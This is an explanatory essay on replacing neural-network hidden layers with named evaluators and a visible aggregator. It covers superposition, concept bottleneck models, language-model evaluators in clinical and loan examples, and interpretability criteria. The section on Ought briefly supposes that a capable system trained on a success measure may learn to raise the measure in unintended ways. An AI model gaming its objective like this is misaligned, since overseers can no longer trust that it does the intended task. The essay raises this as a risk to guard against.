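# Replacing a network's hidden layers with named evaluators, and whether it makes decisions explainable

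## Why hidden layers are called opaque, and what would replace them

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer is made of units, and each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum on. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs come close to the right answers. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and a network with several of them is called a deep network.

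A network's hidden layers compute features, the properties of the input that its output depends on. People call deep networks opaque, or "black boxes", mainly because no one chooses or names these features. When a bank's network turns down a loan application, the bank can print every number in the hidden layers and still be unable to tell the applicant why.

One proposal is to replace the unnamed features with named evaluators and an aggregator. Each evaluator is a separate component that answers one stated question about the input ("Is this applicant's income stable?"), and the aggregator is a visible rule that combines the answers into the decision. An evaluator may be a small classifier, a call to a general-purpose model, or an agent, which here means a language model with its own prompt or training that passes its output to others. Whether this would make decisions explainable depends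 on what is wrong with hidden layers, and a very small network is enough to show most of the problem.

### A network with two hidden units

Suppose a lender has a network with three inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 10: income, debt, and years in the current job. It has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, with weights invented for this example:

h₁ = max(0, 0.6 × income − 0.8 × debt + 0.3 × years)

h₂ = max(0, −0.5 × income + 0.7 × debt + 0.4 × years)

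score = h₁ − 0.5 × h₂

The max(0, …) is a standard function called a ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The lender approves any loan that scores above 2.

An applicant with income 6, debt 3 and four years in the job gets h₁ = 2.4, h₂ = 0.7 and a score of 2.05, which is a narrow approval. Every step of the calculation is visible, but it is unclear what h₁ and h₂ measure. "Financial comfort" doesn't quite describe h₁, which rises with income and falls with debt but also depends on years in the job. No ordinary word describes h₂, which rises with debt and years in the job, falls with income, and counts against the applicant. An applicant with income 2, no debt and four years in the job also has an h₁ of exactly 2.4, although a loan officer would describe the two people quite differently.

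The size of the number also means little. Doubling all the weights going into h₁ and halving the weight coming out of it changes the 2.4 to 4.8 but leaves every decision the same.

The mixing also makes it harder to say what an input does. For the applicant above, one more year in the job adds 0.1 to the score, because it adds 0.3 through h₁ and subtracts 0.2 (half of 0.4) through h₂. For someone with income 8, debt 3 and one year in the job, h₂ is zero and stays zero, so the same extra year adds 0.3. A person can keep track of this with two hidden units but not with thousands.

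### More features than units

This sort of mixing isn't limited to the invented weights. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) described two ways a network can hold information. In a local representation, each thing has its own unit, say one for chimpanzees and another for gorillas. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. Hinton and colleagues granted that local representations are easier to understand and that a pattern seems harder to name than a single unit. They favoured distributed representations anyway, partly because these generalise. If training links the chimpanzee pattern to a liking for onions, the network also becomes more likely to link gorillas to a liking for onions, because the two patterns overlap. A local scheme needs an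 extra mechanism to get the same effect.

Their other argument was efficiency. Suppose the units have to encode the position of a dot in a square. With one unit for each small, separate zone, 100 units form a ten-by-ten grid and can distinguish ten positions along a side, so accuracy grows only with the square root of the number of units. If the zones are large overlapping circles instead, any dot falls inside many of them, and the pattern of active units changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a circle. Accuracy is then proportional to n × r, where n is the number of units and r the radius. For a feature with k dimensions it is proportional to n × r^(k−1), so in six dimensions doubling the radius makes the code 32 times more accurate. Larger zones make the pattern as a whole more precise, even though each unit on its own locates the dot less precisely. This works only when few features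 are present at once, because with many dots in the square the pattern no longer shows which ones are there.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small trained networks can store more features than they have dimensions, which here means more features than units. They call this superposition. The smallest case has two features and one unit, with weights 1 and −1. A positive value means the first feature is present, and a negative value means the second is. If both occur together at full strength, they cancel and the unit's value is zero, the same as when neither is present.

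Elhage and colleagues' main model compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx, then tries to recover the original as x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Each column of W is the direction along which the network stores one feature. During training, storing another feature lowers the error, but directions that are not at right angles interfere, so one feature's presence shows up in the readings of others. In a version without the ReLU, this interference always adds more error than storing the extra feature removes. With the ReLU, which removes negative interference, whether storing the extra feature reduces the overall error depends on sparsity, or how often features are absent. Elhage and colleagues gave the model five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent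 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Features in the pentagon interfere with each other. If the arrows have length one and we ignore the bias b, a single feature at full strength gives a reading of 1 for itself, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, and −0.81 for the other two, which the ReLU removes. This is tolerable, and a negative bias can reduce the 0.31. But if two features that are not neighbours occur together, their arrows add up to one that points at the corner between them, which belongs to a third feature. The two features that are present then read 0.19 each, while the third, which is absent, reads 0.62, so anyone auditing the hidden layer at that moment would identify the wrong feature. Such collisions are rare when the data is sparse, so training does not eliminate them.

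It is less clear how much of this carries over to large networks, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledged about their toy models. They had observed that neurons with one clean meaning seem to be rare in large language models. Neurons with several meanings are usually called "polysemantic". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. It also points out that rare features are the natural candidates for sharing units, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions of their own.

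### Missing labels and missing understanding

The complaint that hidden layers are opaque combines two claims. The first is that they have no labels, which is true because training rewards correct final outputs and doesn't attach words to units. The second, much stronger claim is that people cannot understand them. The small loan network is a counterexample to this second claim. It has no labels, but anyone with a pencil can work out any of its decisions and what would reverse them. For instance, raising the first applicant's debt from 3 to 4 lowers the score from 2.05 to 0.9.

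The stronger claim is disputed for large networks. Some hidden units have plain meanings; Elhage and colleagues cite units that detect curves in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Superposition is also mildly encouraging, since it implies that the features exist but don't line up with single units. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) similarly take the success of sparse autoencoders, which separate the mixed features, to mean that researchers had been looking at the networks in the wrong coordinate system.

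A hidden layer may also have no single correct reading. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, the function that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every sub-network, and 85 of these computed XOR perfectly on their own. They looked for ways to read the units in each of the 85 as logic gates (AND, OR and so on) consistent with the units' actual values. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per sub-network, or about 45,500 in all, most of them incompatible with one another.

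When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the count, though the reduction stopped being statistically clear beyond four gates. These were small networks on simple tasks, and a language model might behave differently. But Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

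Méloux and colleagues leave room for a pragmatic view, on which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and manipulate what the network does. This seems about right for someone who has been refused a loan. The applicant needs to know which facts the refusal was based on and whether changing them would change the result, but doesn't need to know the one true algorithm, if there is one.

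### Two stages, with names in the middle

The replacement is easiest to state as a function in two stages:

y = f(g(x))

Here x is the input, y the decision, g the stage that computes features and f the stage that combines them. An ordinary network fits the same formula, with its hidden layers as g and its last layer as f. In the proposal, g(x) must instead be a list of answers g₁(x), …, gₖ(x), each to a question someone has written in words, and f can use only those answers.

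In the loan case there might be three evaluators, each answering a question with a number from 0 to 1. "Can the applicant meet the repayments out of income?" gets 0.8, "Is the income stable?" gets 0.3, and "Has the applicant repaid earlier loans on time?" gets 0.9. The aggregator multiplies these answers by weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, adds the results, and approves the loan if the total is at least 0.7. The total is 0.67, so the lender refuses, and the low stability answer is the obvious one to check. If the applicant then produces a permanent contract, a loan officer can change the 0.3 to 0.8 and recompute. The total rises to 0.82 and the loan is approved. Overwriting an evaluator's answer by hand and recomputing the decision is called an intervention.

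What ties the names to the numbers? Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, give the usual training objective for models of this type, the best known of which is the concept bottleneck model. In the letters used here, training minimises

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)

where c stands for labels that people have given to the features, L_Y is the error in the decision, L_C is the error in the features, and λ sets how much the feature errors count. If λ is zero, g may hold anything at all that helps f, and the result is an ordinary hidden layer with words written next to it. All of the model's claim to meaning rests on the λ term and on the quality of the labels. When the evaluators are language models that a developer has merely prompted, there may be no such term, and the wording of the question has to do its work.

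With this formula, the opacity remains inside the evaluators. Each is usually a neural network with its own hidden layers, so the loan officer can see that stability scored 0.3 but not why. In 1986, Hinton and colleagues described a similar arrangement, "local at a global scale but global at a local scale", with separate modules for different kinds of thing and distributed patterns inside each. Named evaluators make the boundaries between modules readable. This helps a good deal if the evaluators' questions are the ones people would want to argue about, and much less if the argument is about what happened inside one evaluator.

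The design is older than deep learning. Selfridge (1959), in *Pandemonium*, proposed a pattern recogniser made of many processes running in parallel. The textbook version, as in Oxford University Press's *Sensation & Perception, 4e*, recognises letters. "Feature demons" respond to parts of the pattern, "cognitive demons" take input from particular feature demons, and a "decision demon" gives the winning letter. Selfridge argued for the design partly because an assembly of "quasi-independent modules" is easier to modify than a machine whose parts all interact at once.

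Fifty years later, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, put a layer of named attributes into image recognition. They assembled over 30,000 pictures of animals from 50 classes and a table that linked each class to 85 attributes such as shape and colour. A system that has learned to detect the attributes can recognise an animal it has had no training pictures of, because a person can supply that animal's description from the table. Both Selfridge and Lampert's team mainly wanted parts that people could change or reuse, and explaining decisions came later as a further reason to build such systems.

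### What would count as explainable

"Explainable" and its near-synonym "interpretable" are both used loosely. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers kept claiming interpretability without defining it. He separated two ideas that matter here. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and weights to the output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these categories.

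A model can easily have one of these properties without the other. The two-unit loan network is simulatable, but its unit h₂ has no intuitive explanation. In a system with 400 clearly named evaluators, every part makes sense, but nobody can hold the whole in mind. Lipton concluded that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that an unwieldy enough rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

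He also warned that weights can mislead even when the features are clear. Vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Similarly, adding one evaluator to an aggregator with learned weights could change the sign of another evaluator's weight, even though that evaluator's name and question stay the same.

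Three tests of "explainable" follow from this, and they are the ones that matter for comparing designs:

- Tracing: a person can follow the decision back to the parts that produced it, and knows what each part stands for.
- Prediction: a person can say how the decision would change if the input, or one of the parts, were different.
- Correction: a person can find a mistake and put it right, so that the decision changes accordingly.

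Tracing is close to Lipton's decomposability. Prediction draws on both of his ideas, and researchers can measure it directly. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey that asked people to pick a formula's output from several choices and to answer questions about its behaviour as one variable varied within an interval. Counting right answers is a better guide than asking people whether they feel they understand, since the feeling can be wrong. Hinton and colleagues had already remarked that people who set a network's connections by hand find it easier to think they understand it, often wrongly.

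The idea of correction comes from Lipton's discussion of the law. New European rules suggested that people should be able to contest decisions made by algorithms. Lipton reasoned that a useful explanation must then rest on claims that could turn out to be false, and must offer some way to change the decision if they are. He found little research that addressed this. Hidden units do badly on this test because a value such as h₂ = 0.7 isn't a claim about the applicant that anyone could dispute. An applicant with a permanent contract, however, could show that an income-stability score of 0.3 is wrong.

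## The case for named evaluators

People who favour named evaluators argue mainly that an applicant can dispute a named answer. They say that if a system decides by combining answers to stated questions, a person can trace each decision to those answers, test each evaluator separately, and overrule wrong answers.

### Models that need no separate explanation

The usual way to explain a deep network is to build a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that this is a mistake when the stakes are high. An imitation that always matched the network would make the network unnecessary, so the imitation must sometimes differ. If it agrees with the network 90% of the time, its explanation is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the reader can't tell which cases those are.

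Matching the outputs isn't enough either. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objected that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an imitation can use race even if COMPAS uses only age and criminal history. She also criticized COMPAS because it needs more than 130 factors, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of the forms will contain at least one error.

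Her alternative is a model simple enough to serve as its own explanation. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. The list predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising the share of cases the list gets wrong plus a fixed penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra rule must lower the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included.

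Rudin also recommends scoring systems, which doctors have long drawn up by hand. One of her examples uses five yes/no facts about age and earlier arrests. Four add a point each, and being 40 or older at release subtracts one. A total of 0 means a 26.9% risk of arrest within three years, 1 means 50%, and 4 means 95.3%. These percentages come from the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the total minus one. The same function turns scores into probabilities in several of the systems described below.

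Rudin calls it a myth that such simple models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, the interpretable models did just as well on the data, and one of them won a prize. She thinks this is because finite data usually allow many different models of nearly equal accuracy, a collection she calls the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied enough, it probably includes a simple model. She only suspects that this is common, so a simple model this accurate isn't guaranteed for any particular problem. She also suggested a rule that nobody should deploy a black box for a high-stakes decision when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

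Rudin's best evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age, prior arrests or debt. The pixels of an X-ray have no such meanings, and the words of a doctor's note have them only in context. Named evaluators would turn the image or text into a table of answers, to which a hospital or lender could apply the kind of rule Rudin recommends. This is only part of what she asked for, because each evaluator may still be a deep network. But she does allow for a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones, and named evaluators would fall somewhere in the middle.

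### Why the parts have to stay separate

Giving a system separate parts with sensible names does not make it readable. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, consists of three networks. The first turns observations into a "state", the second predicts the next state, and the third estimates how good a state is and what to do in it. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) points out that training adjusts all three together to maximise reward, so the states that pass between them need not correspond to anything a person would recognise, even though the second network looks like a model of how the game works.

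Ought, a research organisation that built reasoning tools on language models, thought the parts of almost any system would drift from their original jobs. Developers begin with a meaningful division of the task, then adjust every part to improve a measure of the overall result. These adjustments nearly always improve the measure, but they also change what the parts do. Suppose a lender trained its income-stability evaluator on loan outcomes, and applicants from one postcode repaid less often. Training would lower their stability scores even if their incomes were stable, and the evaluator would still be labelled "income stability".

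Andreas Stuhlmüller, a co-founder of Ought, described the choice in a forum comment as one between "end-to-end training" and "decomposition of tasks into human-understandable subtasks". Ought chose decomposition for Elicit, its research assistant. To answer a scientific question, Elicit would propose subquestions, find relevant papers, answer each subquestion from a paper's abstract, and summarise the answers. People can judge each step by its own standard, so developers can train and test it without waiting to see whether the final answer was right.

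Ought's example of a person deciding whether to take iron supplements is even closer to this design. For each study, the person checks whether it addresses the question in a similar population, whether it is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable. These checks form a small system of named evaluators whose aggregator is a logical AND, so the person discards any study that fails one of them.

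Keeping the steps apart also makes it easier to find mistakes. When a model worked out whether a paper had used a placebo, Ought's developers recorded the input and output of every step so that they could see where the reasoning went wrong. Stuhlmüller didn't want the steps to share the larger context. A step given only its own question can't settle the whole matter unobserved, and anything that influences the final answer has to pass through the written intermediate answers. A single model that writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict isn't restricted in this way.

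Two further reasons apply when good outcome data is lacking. A forecast about the next thirty years won't produce a result in time to train on, but people can check the steps of the argument today. And if developers train a capable system on a measure of success, it may learn to raise the measure in ways they didn't want. Ought's answer was to judge each component by how well it does its own task.

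Ought acknowledged that in computer vision and language processing, researchers started with structured systems and then replaced them with end-to-end ones, which did much better on the standard benchmarks. It expected most practical systems to mix the two approaches. One of its examples is a search engine that has a separate module for each question about a web page, such as whether its author is an expert, and learns only the weights between modules from users' ratings. Several of the clinical systems described below are also based on fixed evaluators and a learned aggregator.

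### The concept bottleneck model

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave a general recipe for training a network in which each unit of a middle layer represents a named feature. They take an ordinary network, resize one layer to have one unit per feature, and add a penalty for each unit whose value differs from the label a person gave that feature. Every training example needs an input x, a correct answer y and a list of feature labels c. After training, the network predicts the features itself.

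The first dataset had 36,369 observations of knees from 4,172 patients. The task was to grade osteoarthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, and the named features were ten signs that radiologists had recorded, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second dataset had 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes/no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

Both sets of labels had flaws. The radiologists had recorded eight further signs, including cysts, but Koh and colleagues dropped them because each was absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays and the network couldn't learn them reliably. The model therefore can't identify a cyst, even in a patient who has one. For the birds, a single non-expert had labelled each attribute of each photograph, and the labels were noisy. Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half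 of the crow photographs were labelled "black wings", all of them got that label.

They compared three ways of training the two stages, g (which predicts the features) and f (which computes the decision from those features). As before, L_C is the error in the features and L_Y is the error in the decision.

- Independent: train g to minimise L_C(g(x), c), and separately train f to minimise L_Y(f(c), y). Here f learns from the human labels and receives g's predictions only when the system is in use.
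- Sequential: train g in the same way and freeze it, then train f to minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y). Here f learns from g's predictions, including the wrong ones.
- Joint: train both at once to minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c).

If an income-stability evaluator is right only 70% of the time, independent training still weights its answers as if they were always right. Sequential training would normally give them less weight because they are unreliable. Joint training can also change the evaluator, shifting its answers towards whatever improves the loan decision, which is the drift that worried Ought. A larger λ limits this shift, and when λ is very large the model behaves like the sequential version.

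| Training | Knee X-rays: typical error in the grade | Birds: share misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| End-to-end | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The X-ray error is the root mean square error, on the scale from 0 to 3. On X-rays, all three bottleneck models did at least as well as the end-to-end network, and the sequential one needed only about a quarter of the data to match it. But this was a favourable case, because radiologists use the same signs to assign the grade. Bird species are not defined by the 112 attributes in the dataset, and on birds the bottleneck lowered accuracy by between 2 and 7 percentage points.

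A bottleneck can win because the feature labels give the network extra information to learn from. Koh and colleagues worked this out for a simple linear case with d inputs and k features. With enough training data, the independent model's avoidable error, as a fraction of the end-to-end model's, is at most

((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where σ_Y² is the noise in the answers and σ_C² the noise in the feature labels. With 10 features, 1,000 inputs, answer noise of 1 and label noise of 0.1, the fraction is at most 0.1. If the feature labels are as noisy as the answers, it rises to about 0.5. So the method helps most when a few clean features summarise a large input.

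Named features can also protect against some shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The end-to-end network then misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the bottleneck models between 48% and 50%. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so in training that attribute appeared against many backgrounds and was less correlated with any one of them. Koh and colleagues warned that a different set of features, or a different change in the data, might not give this protection.

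#### Correcting the features

The main attraction of the design is that a person can correct the model's intermediate predictions. Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist who looks at the X-ray, replaces a predicted sign with the correct value and lets the model recompute the grade. Correcting two of the ten signs lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Most of the correct values came from a single radiologist's reading, so a real radiologist could plausibly have supplied them. Koh and colleagues said, however, that proving the benefit would need studies with people.

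How much these corrections help depends on how the model was trained. Of the three models, the independent one was slightly the worst before any corrections and the best once all ten signs were correct, because its second stage had been trained on correct signs. In a joint model whose λ was too small, replacing the predictions with the true values made the grades slightly worse. That model's units no longer represented the signs they were labeled with, so the true values were the wrong inputs for its second stage.

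On the bird task, the models that people could usefully correct had error rates about 5 to 6.5 percentage points higher than the end-to-end network before any correction. The joint model came closest to the end-to-end network, misidentifying 19.9% of birds, but corrections did not improve it. A modified joint model that responded properly to corrections misidentified 22.4%, and the independent model, which responded best, misidentified 24.0%. The gains from correction were optimistic, as Koh and colleagues acknowledged, because the simulated expert never made a mistake and used the same attribute values for every bird of a species.

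The aggregator was also a problem. For the X-rays, f was itself a small three-layer neural network, so its rule was not easy to see. When Koh and colleagues replaced it with a linear model, accuracy stayed about the same but corrections helped less, and they could not explain why.

A newer benchmark, *Measuring What Matters* (2026), supports the main finding. It tests these models on pictures of robots, and true feature labels raised a concept bottleneck model's accuracy by 25.4% on the robots that received corrections. Much depends on who makes the corrections. A language model correctly judged whether a robot has knees for 50% of the robots, while an expert did so for 80%.

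The number of named features now varies widely. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) used six in its user studies to avoid overloading the participants. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling, a language model with a bottleneck of more than 100,000 concepts, which its developers hope to expand to millions. Lipton's worry about unwieldy rule lists applies to a bottleneck of that size.

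### A language model as the evaluator

Koh's method needs people to label every feature in every training example. A language model can answer questions it has had no specific training for, which removes most of that work. McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023), in *CHiLL*, used Flan-T5, a model that fits on a single graphics card, to read hospital records and answer one yes/no question per feature, such as "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?" They then computed

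answer = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

where P(yes) is the probability the model gives to "yes" as its next word. If "yes" gets 0.42, "no" gets 0.28 and other words share the remaining 0.30, the answer is 0.42/0.70 = 0.6. For a long record, the system splits the text into as many as four pieces and keeps the highest answer to each question.

A linear model multiplies each answer by a weight, adds the results and applies the logistic function. Training on patient outcomes changes only these weights, not the language model, so it can't make the language model's answers drift from the questions in the way Ought described.

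McInerney and colleagues tried this on four tasks: identifying a patient's conditions, predicting readmission within 30 days, predicting death in hospital, and classifying chest X-ray reports. For the first three, they asked about the ten most common diagnosis codes and wrote two more questions, on whether the patient had a chronic illness and whether the condition was life-threatening. For the X-ray reports, a radiologist on the team wrote 105 questions. The results below are areas under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

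| Method | Conditions | Readmission | Death | X-ray reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named questions, answers from 0 to 1 | 0.719 | 0.626 | 0.806 | 0.889 |
| Named questions, yes or no only | 0.669 | 0.603 | 0.719 | 0.828 |
| Same language model, asked for the verdict directly | 0.711 | 0.579 | 0.816 | 0.800 |
| Linear model on recorded diagnosis codes | 0.798 | 0.645 | 0.697 | – |
| Linear model on 30,000 word features | 0.830 | 0.694 | 0.872 | 0.952 |
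| Clinical BERT, a trained neural network | 0.820 | 0.661 | 0.874 | 0.991 |

The named questions did clearly better than a direct verdict from the same language model on readmission and X-ray reports, and about as well on the other two tasks. They did worse than Clinical BERT on all four. The comparison on X-ray reports is somewhat unfair, because an automatic labeller had produced the "correct" classes from the text of those same reports, often from words that name the class.

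The reason to accept lower scores is that a doctor can check the answers behind a decision. In one case the system classified a report as showing edema (excess fluid in the lungs), contrary to the official label. The radiologist looked at the answers that had contributed most, which were about fluid in the air sacs, reread the report, and concluded that the label was wrong. In another case the system correctly identified pneumonia, but the linear model had given a negative weight to "consolidation", a typical sign of pneumonia. Someone checking only the final classification would have missed that fault.

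McInerney and colleagues point out that a badly chosen question, such as "Is the patient at risk of death?", would help to predict death but explain almost nothing, because it restates the task. Their own question about life-threatening conditions comes close to doing the same. Adding it and the chronic-illness question raised the score for predicting death from 0.752 to 0.806.

In *Interpretable Cross-Examination Technique (ICE-T)*, Muric, Delay and Minton (2024) let a language model write the questions as well. Their system starts with a main question, such as whether a patient speaks English, and adds four more specific ones, such as whether the records mention an interpreter. It codes "yes" as 1, "no" as 0 and "unknown" as 0.5, and passes the five numbers to a small classifier. With GPT-4, the average score over 17 tasks (micro-F1, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.700 with the main question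 alone to 0.892 with the full system. With the weaker GPT-3.5, it rose from 0.683 to 0.845.

These gains probably overstate what the extra questions contribute. The small classifier was trained on labelled examples, while the single question was used without training. On the English-speaking task, GPT-4's score rose from 0.233 to 0.965, and a classifier could achieve much of that by learning that most patients speak English. Muric and colleagues also tried several classifiers and kept whichever did best on the test data, which inflates the result. Some of those classifiers, such as random forests, combine many decision trees and are hard for a person to read. Their separate test of the number of questions is more informative because it used the same type of classifier throughout. In that test, adding three questions to the first raised the average from 0.76 to 0.80, and further questions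 raised it to 0.82.

Named answers can also be used to generate rules about what would change a decision. *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning* (Balek, Sýkora and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to rate the abstracts of scientific articles for rigour, novelty, replicability and similar qualities. The ratings predicted outcomes such as expert grades about as well as SciBERT, which represents each abstract as 768 unnamed numbers. For a draft of the paper's own abstract, the system produced a rule that raising novelty from low to high and making the work replicable would move the predicted grade from average to best.

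Balek and colleagues therefore suggested rewording the abstract to emphasise both qualities. That would change the evaluator's answers without changing the research. Koh and colleagues had drawn the same distinction for X-rays. An intervention shows what the model would do with a different value, but not what would happen if someone changed what that value describes.

The weights can also come from judgement instead of past outcomes. In *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026), agents propose the criteria, weight them and combine the results using the Analytic Hierarchy Process, an established method that derives weights from judgements about which of two criteria matters more, and by how much. On a set of legal problems, the intermediate reasoning came closer to that of experts. The agents can give a reason for each weight, which fitting weights to data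 doesn't provide, but the reason is only as good as their judgement.

### Finding faults by reading the questions

*Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) is the best example of people testing and correcting such a system part by part. The goal was to predict which children have a traumatic brain injury after a blow to the head, so that doctors can avoid unnecessary CT scans. An AI agent read emergency-department notes, proposed yes/no questions and built a linear model from the best five. A team that included an emergency doctor then reviewed the five questions and their weights, changed the instructions or the data, and ran the agent again.

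The first model scored 0.92 on the same measure, which surprised the team. One of its five questions was whether the child had a brain bleed. Doctors usually learn that from the CT scan, but the team found that many of the children had arrived from other hospitals with a diagnosis already in their notes. Another question was whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard measure of consciousness. A mention reflects how the doctor writes notes more than how the child is doing. The team removed the children who had already had scans and required every question to be about the patient. The score fell to 0.90, which was more believable.

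In the second model, a normal result on the coma scale in a patient aged two or older raised the predicted risk. The team responded by accepting only questions whose weights had the sign that a language model expected on clinical grounds, and the score stayed at 0.90. This repair is less convincing. As Lipton's flu example showed, the other features in a model can give a weight a surprising sign, so forcing the expected sign makes the model easier to defend but not necessarily truer.

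The third model scored 0.93 at one hospital campus and 0.71 at the other. Comparing the two sites would have exposed this gap in any model, even an opaque one. The named questions helped explain it, because the team could see that the most important one, about loss of consciousness, separated the cases well at the first campus and poorly at the second. After the team gave both campuses equal weight in training, the model scored 0.93 and 0.80, and 0.91 overall. PECARN, the rule doctors most commonly use for this decision, scored 0.75 on the same notes, although its designers' main aim was to miss no injuries.

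Rudin had a similar experience predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The large improvements came when the team read the models, noticed problems in the data and fixed them. This suggests that comparing an interpretable model with a black box on a fixed dataset may understate the value of interpretability. The benefit also depends on having someone who knows the subject well enough to notice such problems, such as someone who knows that a brain bleed shows up on a scan.

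### One loan from start to finish

Suppose a lender has three evaluators that read an applicant's bank statements and credit file. They answer whether the applicant has a stable income, a long credit history and a missed payment, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The aggregator, with weights invented for this example, is

score = −1 + 1.5 × (stable income) + 1.0 × (long credit history) − 2.0 × (missed payment)

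The logistic function turns the score into a probability of repayment, and the lender approves any loan with a probability above 0.5.

For one applicant, all three answers are yes. The score is −1 + 1.5 + 1.0 − 2.0 = −0.5, which gives a probability of 0.38, and the lender refuses the loan. When the applicant asks why, a loan officer can point to the missed payment, the only answer that counted against the loan. The applicant produces a letter from the bank showing that the payment went out on time. The officer changes that answer to no and recomputes. The score is now −1 + 1.5 + 1.0 = 1.5, the probability is 0.82, and the lender approves the loan.

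This system passes the tracing test as far back as the three answers, because the officer can see what each one means and how much it contributed. It passes the prediction test for any change in the answers. For example, a missed payment keeps the score at or below −0.5, so no applicant who has missed one will get a loan. Without a missed payment, a stable income is enough by itself (a probability of 0.62), while a long credit history alone gives exactly 0.5, which is just short. The system also passes the correction test if someone has a document to check the answer against.

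The evaluator is still opaque, so nobody can say why it reported a missed payment that never happened. McInerney and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in CHiLL. The officer corrected one answer but didn't change the evaluator, so the next applicant with a similar statement may get the same wrong answer. The officer also can't say how a different bank statement would change the answers, so the prediction test fails for changes in the input. Anyone can see that a missed payment lowers the score by two points, but the formula doesn't show why it should be two rather than one.

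CHiLL got its better results with answers between 0 and 1, but these make a decision even harder to explain. If the evaluator outputs 0.6 for the missed payment instead of 1, the penalty shrinks to 1.2, the score becomes 0.3 and the probability 0.57. The lender would then approve the loan because the language model's answer was less certain, even though the false missed payment was still on file. The officer could show the applicant every step of the arithmetic but not where the 0.6 came from.

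## The case for agents whose roles are learned

A system of named evaluators can use only the facts its designers thought to ask about. If a lender's three questions cover income, credit history and missed payments, and some fourth fact predicts repayment better than any of them, the system can't learn to use it, but an ordinary hidden layer might. This is the main argument for copying a network's layers more closely. In that design, separate agents still pass written messages, but nobody tells them what to look for, and training determines what each one contributes.

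The argument has some historical support. End-to-end systems overtook structured ones in computer vision and language processing, as Ought conceded, and Koh's bottleneck models lost accuracy when classifying birds. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton argued from such cases that lasting progress comes from methods that learn and scale with computing power.

*Building LLM Agent Systems the Deep Learning Way* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026) also makes a practical complaint, that developers tend to borrow the design of an agent system from another field, such as computer memory, and then adjust it by trial and error for one kind of task. The paper proposes treating prompts like a network's weights and searching automatically for a good arrangement of parts. This search did 11% better than randomly designed arrangements, though those are easier to beat than a competent designer's.

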